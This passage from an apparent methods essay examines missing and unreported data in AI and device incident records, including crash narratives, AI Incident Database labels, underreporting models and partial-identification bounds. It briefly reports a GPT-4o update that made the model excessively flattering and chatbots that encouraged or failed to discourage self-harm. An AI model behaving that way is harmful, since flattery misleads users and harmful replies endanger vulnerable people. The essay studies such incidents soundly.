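The calculations so far treat every filled field as correct. In the device reports, only the event type field indicates severity, and Babic and colleagues found entries that didn't match the written descriptions. Two of the 943 reports have the event type "Death". In one, the death was unrelated to the glucose meter, according to a later clarification. In the other, the user's husband mentioned many health complications, and nothing indicated that the meter was involved.

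With a uniform prior, two deaths in 943 reports give a posterior mean of 0.32% for the share of reports that involve a death due to the device. Reclassifying both deaths lowers the mean to 0.11%. For rare harms, a couple of wrong entries can matter more than hundreds of blanks. A recorded event date may also be an estimate, because the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* defines it as the actual date or a best estimate.

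An analyst who reads the data files should also distinguish the FDA's location codes for "unknown", "no information" and "not applicable" from one another and from empty fields. "Not applicable" is an answer, whereas "no information" may mean that someone asked and got no reply, and an empty field may mean that nobody asked. Of the 943 missing locations, 574 were coded "no information" and 369 were empty. If these two groups have different causes, a single model of missingness won't fit both.

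### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Each report has structured fields and a narrative that the operator writes. When the narrative leaves out a fact, an outsider can sometimes find it in the structured fields.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the narratives without showing it the structured fields. One question was whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The model was to answer "no" unless the narrative gave a reason to report it, such as an injury, an airbag deployment or police attendance. Jang then looked for crashes where a structured field recorded one of these facts but the model had answered "no", and checked whether the narrative mentioned the fact:

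| Fact in the structured fields | Crashes | Model answered "no" | Narrative also silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 20 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployment | 112 | 20 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Name of a police agency | 512 | 240 | 237 (46.3%) |

The last column understates how often narratives omit these facts. If a narrative left out an injury but mentioned an airbag, the model would answer "yes", and the crash would not be in the count. So at least 18 of the 241 narratives omitted a recorded injury.

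The omissions alone are not evidence of MNAR. We would also need to know whether narratives omit injury information more often, or less often, when someone was hurt. Jang doesn't report how many narratives of crashes without injuries state that no one was hurt, so we can't make that comparison. The differences between the rows are consistent with MCAR, which allows one fact to be missing more often than another.

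The counts show that an analyst can't treat silence as "no". Treating it as a blank can also bias the estimate if writers tend to mention injuries but not their absence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 crashes injure someone. Narratives mention injuries in 90 of those crashes, and 270 of the other 900 narratives state that nobody was hurt. Among the 360 narratives that address the question, 25% report an injury, though the true share is 10%. Whether a value was recorded also depended on the value itself in the running example of the register, but the estimate there was too low because severe incidents were harder to record.

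High accuracy on the readable narratives wouldn't reveal this problem. Jang could compare the model's injury grade with the structured field in only 623 of 2,653 crashes. The two agreed in 97.9% of those 623, which suggests that the model reads narratives accurately but doesn't show what happened in the other 2,030 crashes.

The coding of who struck whom provides stronger evidence that the true value matters. Structured data on where the vehicles made contact show the automated vehicle as the striking party in 26 crashes. Working from the narratives, the model coded it that way in only 7 of them. The automated vehicle's overall share as striking party fell from 10.7% in the structured data to 4.1% in the model's coding. Jang had told the model to judge by the geometry of the contact and ignore fault, and attributes the shift to the operators' framing.

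This is misclassification rather than missing data, since the model gave an answer. But the effect resembles MNAR, because one true value is much more likely than the other to disappear from the coded data. With a uniform prior, this small sample (7 out of 26) gives a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.46 for the model's chance of recognising such a crash. Even the upper end is well below the model's 87% accuracy on the striking role across all the crashes Jang could score. The contact data may contain errors too, and a different model might be less sensitive to framing. Jang sensibly used the structured data for this field in the main analysis.

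An analyst's software can also create MNAR data from a structured field that was complete. In the field for the type of driver or operator, Waymo enters "None" for a driverless vehicle, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only "None" as driverless selects 455 Waymo crashes and one other. If the software read the word "None" as an empty field, it would delete the value for those crashes and no others.

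### Cause labels in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database relies on public sources, which rarely give the technical cause of a failure. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced labels for a system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". The database's *GMF* page defines a known cause as one that almost certainly contributed to the failure, and a potential cause as one that probably did.

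In the 2022 pilot, annotators labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and 51% of the labels for goals, technologies and causes were only potential. Pittaras and McGregor describe goals as nearly always known, so the share was probably higher for technologies and causes. If every goal was known, it was about 61%.

Coverage has grown but remains partial. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports 188 incidents with these labels and 214 with labels from a separate harm taxonomy, out of more than 750. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,366 incidents for March 2026. It finds that core fields such as the title and date are nearly always filled, while the taxonomy labels are optional and inconsistent. *Open Problems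 in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the taxonomies the database hosts covers all of its incidents.

A missing cause label may therefore mean only that nobody has annotated the incident. These blanks would be MCAR if annotators had picked incidents at random, but they seem to have favoured older kinds of system. Among the current labels, autonomous driving is the most common known goal, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24. No kind of image, video or voice generation is among the top five, the fifth of which has 15 incidents. Yet such generators now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which covers the whole database. The blanks could still be MAR given the date and the type of system, both of which the analyst can usually see.

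Some cause fields are blank because there was no technical failure to record. Paeth and colleagues point out that the cause taxonomy covers technical failures, while many incidents involve people deliberately misusing a system that worked as designed. A deepfake used for fraud, for example, may have no technical cause, and imputing one would then add a failure that didn't happen.

Editorial policy produces further blanks. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to remove uninformative "Unknown" tags and to leave out a specific name if the sources don't support one. They also don't require editors to research the systems involved in old incidents whenever they update a record. An empty field can mean that an editor looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Blanks that depend only on a record's age are MAR given the date.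 MAR is more doubtful for the developer field, which stays empty if the sources don't identify a developer. If journalists name famous companies more readily than obscure ones, the developer's identity affects whether the database records it, and the blanks are MNAR.

### Causes that only an investigation can find

Even complete annotation would leave many causes unknown. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that public databases usually lack the activity logs and internal documents needed to identify a cause. Their example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Users could see the flattery, but finding a possible cause took an inquiry by OpenAI itself, which suggested that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to produce it. Most incidents have no such account. *Who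 is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) finds a lack of incident reporting by developers, by the organisations that use their systems and by governments.

For causes to be missing at random, incidents with a known cause must have the same mix of causes as otherwise similar incidents whose cause is unknown. This could hold if investigators chose cases by severity and the database recorded that severity. It would fail if some causes were easier to discover than others. Suppose half of all failures come from poor access controls, which outsiders can often detect, and half from flawed training data, which usually takes a developer to find. If the public learns the cause of 80% of the access failures and 20% of the training-data failures, access failures will make up 80% of the known causes instead of 50%.

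The database's labels are consistent with this. "Unsafe exposure or access" is a known cause in 47 incidents and isn't among the five most common potential causes, the fifth of which has 15 incidents, so at least 76% of its labels are "known". "Limited dataset" is a potential cause in 26 incidents and isn't among the five most common known causes, the fifth of which has 36 incidents, so at most 58% of its labels are "known". Annotators' certainty therefore varies with the cause they assign. This evidence is only suggestive, because the potential labels may be wrong and the two causes may occur in different kinds of system.

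A legal duty to report would help with facts that companies hold but don't publish. Paeth and colleagues distinguish these from facts that nobody can obtain, for instance because the logs never captured them or were destroyed. If a company destroyed logs because of what they showed, the resulting blanks would be MNAR under any reporting law.

### Inferred causes are not observations

When an incident's reports lack technical detail, annotators first identify the system's goal. They then infer the likely technology and cause from expert knowledge and the labels of earlier incidents with the same goal. This is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, and Pittaras and McGregor have annotators attach the supporting text and their reasoning. But a cause inferred this way depends partly on the labels of other incidents, so it adds less evidence than an investigation would.

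Counting such labels as observations makes the same mistake as filling each blank once with its most likely value. Suppose investigators traced six of ten translation failures to biased training data, and annotators then assigned that cause to 40 uninvestigated failures. Counting those 40 labels as observations would move the 95% interval for the share caused by biased data from 0.31–0.83 to about 0.81–0.97.

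Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. MIT lists incomplete reports among the likely reasons for the low agreement. Several language models matched the experts' later consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This supports using models to apply labels consistently, but both sets of ratings were based on the same reports, so agreement between them can't supply facts that the reports omit. MIT's causal labels don't fill in the missing technical causes either, because they cover only whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose.

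Some older labels in the AI Incident Database record missing evidence as an answer, so a field can look complete when it isn't. The database's *CSETv0* page covers about 100 incidents. Annotators marked the severity as unclear in 16 and the type of failure as unclear in 22, and they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred or been narrowly avoided in 44. The field for lives lost has 8 incidents marked "true", 92 marked "false" and none marked "unclear", but "false" is defined as no evidence of a death. Treating all 92 as confirmed cases without a death therefore assumes that public sources would have reported any death.

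## What do unreported incidents do to the estimate?

All the labels discussed so far belong to reported incidents. Unreported incidents are missing from the records, so their number is unknown.

### Report counts identify only a product

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability λ, the failure rate, and each failure reaches the database with probability π, the reporting probability. Each use then produces a report with probability λπ, and over n uses

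expected reports = n × λ × π

If a million uses have led to 100 reports, λπ is about 0.0001. Many pairs of values have that product:

| Reporting probability | Failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 |

If uses are independent, the number of reports has a binomial distribution that depends only on n and the product λπ. Any given count therefore has the same probability under all three rows, so by Bayes' rule, observing it does not change the analyst's relative belief in them.

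More reports narrow the interval for the product but don't determine the failure rate. With a uniform prior on the product, 100 reports from a million uses give a 95% interval of 0.000082 to 0.000122, and 10,000 reports from 100 million uses give 0.000098 to 0.000102. All three rows still fit the larger set of reports, and the failure rate is not recoverable in Tian's sense.

An analyst can still get an interval for the failure rate by putting a prior on the reporting probability. Suppose this prior is log-uniform between 0.001 and 0.1, so that every order of magnitude in that range is equally plausible, and the prior on the failure rate is also log-uniform. The 95% credible interval for the failure rate then runs from about 0.0011 to 0.09. It is almost the same with 100 reports as with 10,000, because its width comes almost entirely from the prior on reporting.

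### The denominator may be missing too

The calculation above assumed that the number of uses was known. For most AI systems it isn't, so a single incident count depends on three unknown factors. Tech Policy Press describes autonomous vehicles as the one field where this problem largely doesn't exist, because regulators can see miles driven. In hiring, nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when AI takes part in screening and vendors don't report volumes, so nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences.

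In healthcare, analysts also have to choose whether to count model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Suppose ten patients come to harm over 1,000 hospital stays, and in each stay AI systems produce 300 outputs and clinicians respond to five of them. The rate of harm is then 1% per stay, 0.2% per AI-assisted decision and 0.003% per output. Most health records don't flag AI-assisted decisions, so hospitals can currently approximate only the rate per stay.

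Exposure is even harder to estimate for deliberate harm. For cyberattacks, exposure means the number of attempts, and attackers don't disclose the ones that fail. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that 1,500 to 2,500 financial firms worldwide have at least 1,000 employees, but finds no way to estimate how often attackers target them, so it gives no trend.

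### Reporting changes the shares as well

An analyst might give up on the failure rate and ask only what share of incidents are severe. The total number of incidents then cancels, but the reporting probabilities don't. Let p be the true severe share of N incidents, and let severe and other incidents reach the database with probabilities π₁ and π₂. The expected numbers of reports are Npπ₁ and N(1 − p)π₂. Dividing one by the other gives

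reported odds = true odds × (π₁ / π₂)

In the register, the filled records have a severe share of 20%, so the reported odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If severe incidents are 20 times as likely as others to reach the database, the true odds are 0.25/20 = 0.0125, which means a true share of about 1.2%. Other ratios give very different answers:

| Severe incidents' reporting probability, relative to others | True share behind a reported 20% |
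|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 56% |
| 1 times | 20% |
| 5 times | 4.8% |
| 20 times | 1.2% |
| 100 times | 0.25% |

The credible interval moves with the estimate. At a ratio of 20, the interval of 0.12 to 0.32 becomes 0.007 to 0.023, which doesn't overlap with the original.

Blank fields can bias the estimate in the opposite direction from unreported incidents. In the earlier example, the severity field was blank more often for severe incidents, so the estimate was 20% even though 40% of all 100 records were severe. If severe incidents were also 20 times as likely as others to be recorded, they would make up about 3% of all incidents. An analyst who corrected only for the blanks would then move the estimate from 20% to 40%, further from the true share.

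Some comparisons remain accurate even when incidents go unreported. The odds that a reported incident was severe were 8/12 for physical systems and 4/36 for software, an odds ratio of 6. If severity multiplies the reporting probability by the same factor for both types of system, that factor cancels and the true odds ratio is also 6. The condition fails if, for instance, a fatal robot accident always makes the news while a death linked to software often doesn't.

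*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* discusses an apparent real case of distorted odds in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In the 2025 edition, 927 of 3,336 security incidents in finance and insurance (28%) were confirmed breaches, but the share was about 87% among organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The paper's explanation is that large institutions have to disclose breaches and so investigate them thoroughly, but probably resolve other incidents internally. If their true share were also 28%, a breach at a large institution would be about 17 times as likely as another incident to reach Verizon. The 28% has its own selection problems, so the 17 is only a rough indication that ratios of this size can occur.

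### How the two main databases find incidents

The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in links, for which they get no reward. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about it, though some set up keyword alerts or search actively. Editors then decide whether the incident qualifies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven submitter names, including "Anonymous", accounted for 70% of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. One person had submitted 23%. The most common source of reports was the Guardian.

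The earliest records in the AI Incident Database came from web searches. A research assistant took keywords from an initial set of links, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. The database therefore advises readers to treat its collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles as a check. From about 1,000 AI-related events a day, this process identifies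 between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards.

OECD's *Event Registry data* gives a recall of 90% for the model that AIM used before November 2024, meaning that the model found 90% of the true examples in a test set of 339 samples of news text. This recall covers only incidents that a journalist has already written about, so it is not the probability that an incident gets reported.

Before that, an incident has to pass the earlier filters, starting with detection. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six filters in all and stresses that their biases multiply. If severe incidents are 1.65 times as likely as others to pass each filter, they are about 20 times (1.65⁶) as likely to enter the database.

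Incident records are likely to include a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in the United States, but unlikely to include a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because the harm is diffuse and no single victim may have the means to pursue it. Company disclosures rarely make up for such omissions. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents to American securities filings, and the companies involved had reported 33 of them in those filings.

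### Fourteen entries and millions of conversations

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* makes the most detailed attempt to compare database entries with an independent estimate. The estimate is of the number of conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which Americans sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them.

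A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both entries for 2024 describe individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three describe safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three are composite entries, which each cover a pattern or a large group of events.

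The language model also estimated how many harms each entry covered. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries account for almost all of the increase. One concerns a range of chatbot personas that seem designed to promote harm. The other concerns an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures exposure rather than how many users got a harmful answer.

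AIM produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No source counts the harmful conversations directly, so the paper builds an estimate from proxies:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The paper fills in the months between by interpolation.
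2. About 18% of those users were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up to all chatbots gives about 34 million American weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper applies this figure to every chatbot and every week. That comes to about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
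4. From OpenAI's figures on how its models handle such conversations, the paper takes 60% of responses as undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Adding up the months gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
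| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful conversations per conversation seeking support | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The paper concludes that harm per exposure fell while total harm rose, a pattern it labels "mitigating". It gives this label a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", where harm per exposure rises too. These weights depend on the researchers' rough judgement that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. On those assumptions, the 95% range for harm per exposure is about 0.18 to 1.7 times the 2024 level, which is consistent with no change.

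The incident entries contribute almost nothing to this conclusion. Harmful conversations equal exposure times the share of undesirable responses, so an error in the number of users hardly affects harm per exposure. The 60% for 2024 is an assumption from step 4, and the fall in 2025 comes from OpenAI's measurements of its own models. Those measurements used conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. If the models respond better in ordinary conversations, 2.4 million is too high. The fall is plausible for ChatGPT, but the paper has to assume that other chatbots improved equally, including the companion apps popular with teenagers.

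Even if the estimates are ten times too high, the databases record only a tiny fraction of the harm. They contain two entries for 2.4 million conversations, or fewer than one per million. This kind of harm is also unusually hard to report, because conversations are private and usually become news only if someone dies.

### Does a stable bias cancel in a trend?

The paper argues that trends are more robust than levels, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods measured in the same way. The algebra supports this:

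reports₂ / reports₁ = (exposure₂ / exposure₁) × (failure rate₂ / failure rate₁) × (π₂ / π₁)

If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, the last factor is 1, and the size of that probability doesn't affect the comparison. A rise from 100 to 150 reports at constant exposure then means the failure rate rose by 50%, whether one in ten failures reaches the database or one in a thousand.

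The self-harm case doesn't fit that assumption well. An analyst who relied on it and divided database entries by exposure would get 2 entries per 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 per 12 million in 2025. Harm per exposure would seem to have doubled, whereas the paper estimates that it fell by almost half. If the paper's estimates are right, a harmful conversation was 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024. The evidence is thin because individual cases rose only from two to six, and chance could explain why they rose faster than the estimated harm. The paper's own procedure for database trends is to abstain when either period has fewer than three matches.

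There are also specific reasons to expect the reporting probability to change. AIM switched from a trained text classifier to general-purpose language models in November 2024, near the end of the first of the two years compared. OECD has been reclassifying older events with the new method, so the switch's effect on the jump from 8 to 77 matches depends on how much of that work was complete. One person can supply almost a quarter of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so a change in a single volunteer's habits could alter the counts. News coverage also changes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's data into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

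A trend in reports can mislead even when every reporting probability stays fixed. Suppose a system fails 10,000 times a year, and the database records 20% of severe failures and 1% of others. If the severe share rises from 1% to 5%, the expected number of reports rises from 119 to 195, a 64% increase, although the number of failures hasn't changed.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, makes a larger-scale comparison of trends in incidents and use. It combines database incidents, lawsuits and company disclosures into an incident index, and users, messages, computation and spending into a use index. From 2023 to 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by over 80%. The fall appeared in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources.

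That check shows that the result doesn't depend on one source, but it can't rule out a decline in reporting that affects most of them. If the failure rate had stayed constant, the reporting probability would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level to produce the same fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that individual incidents are getting less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that in the AI Incident Database this heavily outweighs the effect of growing public attention. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%, though better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. The data support the view that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but they don't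 establish how much safer each use has become.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days, so its records are a rare check on a media-based database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these records with 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database. The full set covers July 2014 to February 2025, and the comparison starts in January 2019. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span 74.) The AI Incident Database had at most four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

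The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.199 at best, with a lag of two months, and that correlation was not statistically significant.

The researchers then assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", separately for each series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

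κ = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

The agreement between the two series was barely better than chance. An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes found five in the California data and three in the AI Incident Database, and two appeared in both. The AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports, did not show the California shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

This bears on the claim about stable bias, because the phase rules use each month's distance from its own series' average, along with the local trend, so a constant reporting probability would largely drop out. But two other things could have lowered the agreement. The 75 incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, so the two series don't cover the same vehicles. The counts are also very small. If California had averaged 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation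 of 5, and the database had picked up a random 6% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.37, even with a constant reporting probability. The result shows that an analyst with only the database couldn't have recovered the pattern in the mandatory reports, but it doesn't prove that reporting habits changed.

Reading the reports worked better than counting them. From the database alone, the researchers identified when the operator Cruise expanded in California (June 2022) and when it left (October 2023). These dates bracket the period of greatest risk in the California data. The researchers acknowledge that this method finds changes in the number of vehicles on the road but doesn't measure the risk per mile.

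They also tried to correct for changing attention in a second case, 296 deepfake incidents. Their model used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity, and it used the popularity of open-source deepfake tools as a proxy for exposure. The adjusted risk rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The increase remained under different model settings, but there is no mandatory record of deepfakes to check it against. The adjustment could also remove part of a real increase, because people may search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more harm.

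### When is a count a safe lower bound?

Even if a database can't give the failure rate or its trend, it might still give a minimum. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* calls database counts a "hard lower bound" on harm, and argues that underreporting is so common that even a count with some duplicates will usually be below the true total. That is probably right for most kinds of harm, but it isn't guaranteed.

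Suppose a database has C entries for some kind of incident, and a share g of them describe real and distinct incidents of that kind. If N such incidents happened and the reporting probability is π, then gC = πN. The raw count C is therefore a lower bound on N exactly when π is at most g.

AIM's self-harm matches show how low that share can be. Only four of the 85 entries, or about 5%, were distinct individual cases. 85 would be a safe minimum for the number of such cases only if no more than 5% of them reached the news. Coverage that low is very likely for harmful conversations but much less likely for fatal crashes of driverless cars, which attract heavy coverage. If ten such crashes happened and a database listed nine of them twice each, its 18 entries would overstate the total of ten.

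Duplicates are common in AIM because the system adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can create a second entry. In 2026 AIM alone listed 9,218 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* combined AIM with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, removed AIM reports that didn't describe actual harm from AI, and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents across all three.

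Entries can also describe unproven harm. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and OECD doesn't independently verify the news stories behind AIM. *Whose Risks Count?* cautions that such databases contain allegations as well as established facts. A count of unproven lawsuits gives a minimum number of allegations, some of which may be wrong. Hazards, which made up 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 entries in 2026, don't belong in a minimum count of harms.

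Composite entries cause the largest errors. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, the language model's harm estimate for 21 matching entries ran from 23 to 970,166. For wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, it found six matching entries for 2024 and estimated the harm at 15 to 71 people. A list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union has ten documented cases, two of them from 2024. The list is incomplete, so there may well have been 15 arrests that year, but 15 isn't a documented minimum until someone reads the six entries and counts the people in them.

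An analyst can get a cautious lower bound on the failure rate by counting only distinct cases with established harm and dividing by the largest plausible exposure. Because the reporting probability can't exceed 1, 100 such cases from at most a million uses imply a failure rate of at least about 0.0001, or 0.00008 after allowing for chance. These counts can't establish a trend, since each is only a minimum for its year. If two genuine cases are reported one year and six the next, the true number may still have fallen. The counts also can't give an upper bound on the failure rate unless the analyst can say how low the reporting probability might be.

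## What bounds hold when the reason for missing data is unknown?

The effect of blank fields is easier to bound than that of unreported incidents, because the analyst can count the blanks. In the register of 100 records, severity is "severe" in 12, "not severe" in 48 and blank in 40. The severe share is 0.12 if none of the blank records describes a severe incident, and 0.52 if all 40 do. The share among these 100 incidents lies in that range whatever the reason for the blanks.

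The range includes 0.40, the true share in the earlier example where severe incidents were harder to record. Both intervals calculated by treating the blanks as ignorable, 0.12 to 0.32 and 0.14 to 0.35, exclude it.

### Filling the blanks in every possible way

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general argument. An overall share is a weighted average of the share among filled records and the share among blank ones:

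P(severe) = P(severe | filled) × P(filled) + P(severe | blank) × P(blank)

For the register, the overall severe share is 0.2 × 0.6 + q × 0.4, where q is the severe share among the blank records. The data give every number except q, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall share lies between 0.12 and 0.52. The width of this range, 0.40, equals the share of blank records. Manski calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a set of values smaller than the logical range but larger than a single point.

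The range from 0.12 to 0.52 covers only the incidents in the register. To cover the population they came from, the analyst has to add sampling uncertainty at each end. With a uniform prior, filling in every blank as "not severe" gives a Beta(13, 89) posterior, whose 95% interval starts at 0.07. Filling in every blank as "severe" gives Beta(53, 49), whose 95% interval ends at 0.62. The range from 0.07 to 0.62 holds at least 97.5% of the posterior that the complete register would have given, whatever the missing values are.

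More records of the same kind would narrow the outer limits only a little. With ten times as many, the limits would be about 0.10 and 0.55, and no number of records would bring them inside 0.12 and 0.52.

The other fields in the records don't narrow the range by themselves. The severe share is between 0.20 and 0.70 for press records and between 0.07 and 0.40 for company records, and weighting these by 40 and 60 records gives 0.12 to 0.52 again. An assumption that links the groups can narrow it. If the severe share were the same for press and company incidents, it would have to lie in both ranges, so between 0.20 and 0.40. Manski calls this an intersection bound.

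That assumption is hard to believe because newspapers favour severe incidents. A change in the reporting form halfway through the year would be a better basis if incidents before and after it were alike. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", because stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

### Bound and Collapse

Ramoni and Sebastiani apply the same idea to the tables of a Bayesian network, in a method they call Bound and Collapse. The first step finds the lowest and highest posterior mean that any completion of the records could give. Take a row with n filled records, nₖ of them in category k, and m blank ones. The prior has parameter αₖ for that category, and its parameters add up to α:

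lowest mean = (αₖ + nₖ) / (α + n + m)

highest mean = (αₖ + nₖ + m) / (α + n + m)

With a uniform prior, the posterior mean for the press row ranges from 9/42 to 29/42, or 0.21 to 0.69. This is slightly narrower than the range without the prior, 0.20 to 0.70, because the prior adds two imaginary records. The two ranges converge as the register grows and the prior matters less.

The second step collapses the range to a point. It uses φₖ, the probability that a blank record belongs to category k:

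estimate = (αₖ + nₖ + φₖm) / (α + n + m)

If the blanks are missing at random, the analyst can estimate φₖ from the filled records. For the press row that gives 9/22, so the collapsed estimate is also 9/22, or 0.41, which equals the exact posterior mean. φₖ can also represent any other pattern of missing data, so an analyst who suspects that companies hide severe incidents can raise it.

When nothing is known about the blanks, Ramoni and Sebastiani set φₖ to one divided by the number of categories, so the estimate depends on how many categories the form has. For the whole register, with two categories, the estimate is 33/102, or 0.32. If the form had offered five levels of severity and only the top level counted as severe, the same rule would give 21/105, or 0.20, from the same incidents.

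Scutari points out that the width of the first step's range shows how reliable an estimate is. The collapse discards that information. Ramoni and Sebastiani put a Dirichlet distribution around the collapsed estimate, but they set its precision by counting every record whose parent fields are filled. In the press row they would count all 40 records, including the 20 without a severity, so the interval is about as overconfident as the one from filling each blank once. The bounds are more useful than the collapsed estimate for reporting uncertainty.

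### How much does the prior matter?

The bounds above use a single prior. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, replaces it with a set. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) describes the set as all Dirichlet priors with the same total weight s, whatever their means. After N filled records, nₖ of them in category k, the posterior mean for that category lies between

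lower = nₖ / (N + s)

upper = (nₖ + s) / (N + s)

The set of priors used earlier to illustrate credal intervals was this model with s = 2. For 12 severe records out of 60, it gives a range of 0.194 to 0.226, which is only 0.03 wide, while the blanks produce a range 0.40 wide. Allowing for both the choice of prior and the blanks gives 12/102 to 54/102, or 0.118 to 0.529, which is only slightly wider than the range from the blanks alone. An analyst using this register should therefore be much more concerned about the blanks than about the prior.

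The prior matters more when counts are small. According to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), s determines how quickly the two limits converge as records accumulate, and Walley suggested a value of 1 or 2. The analyst must choose s independently of the data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with single causes that disable several components at once, concludes that s = 2 makes the bounds respond too quickly to the data when a count is zero.

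If none of the register's 60 filled records had been severe, the model's upper limit would be 2/62, or 0.032. This is the highest posterior mean in the set, and a reader who took it for an upper bound on the severe share would be too confident. The ordinary 95% upper bound under a uniform prior would be higher, at 0.048.

### Conservative updating

Missing values also cause trouble when an analyst uses a finished network to judge a new incident. *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, gives a medical example. One percent of people have a disease, and a test detects it without error, but a patient's result is missing. The probability that the patient is healthy is 0.99 if the laboratory is equally likely to lose positive and negative results. That probability is 0 if the laboratory loses only positive results and 1 if it loses only negative ones. Without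 any knowledge of how results go missing, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

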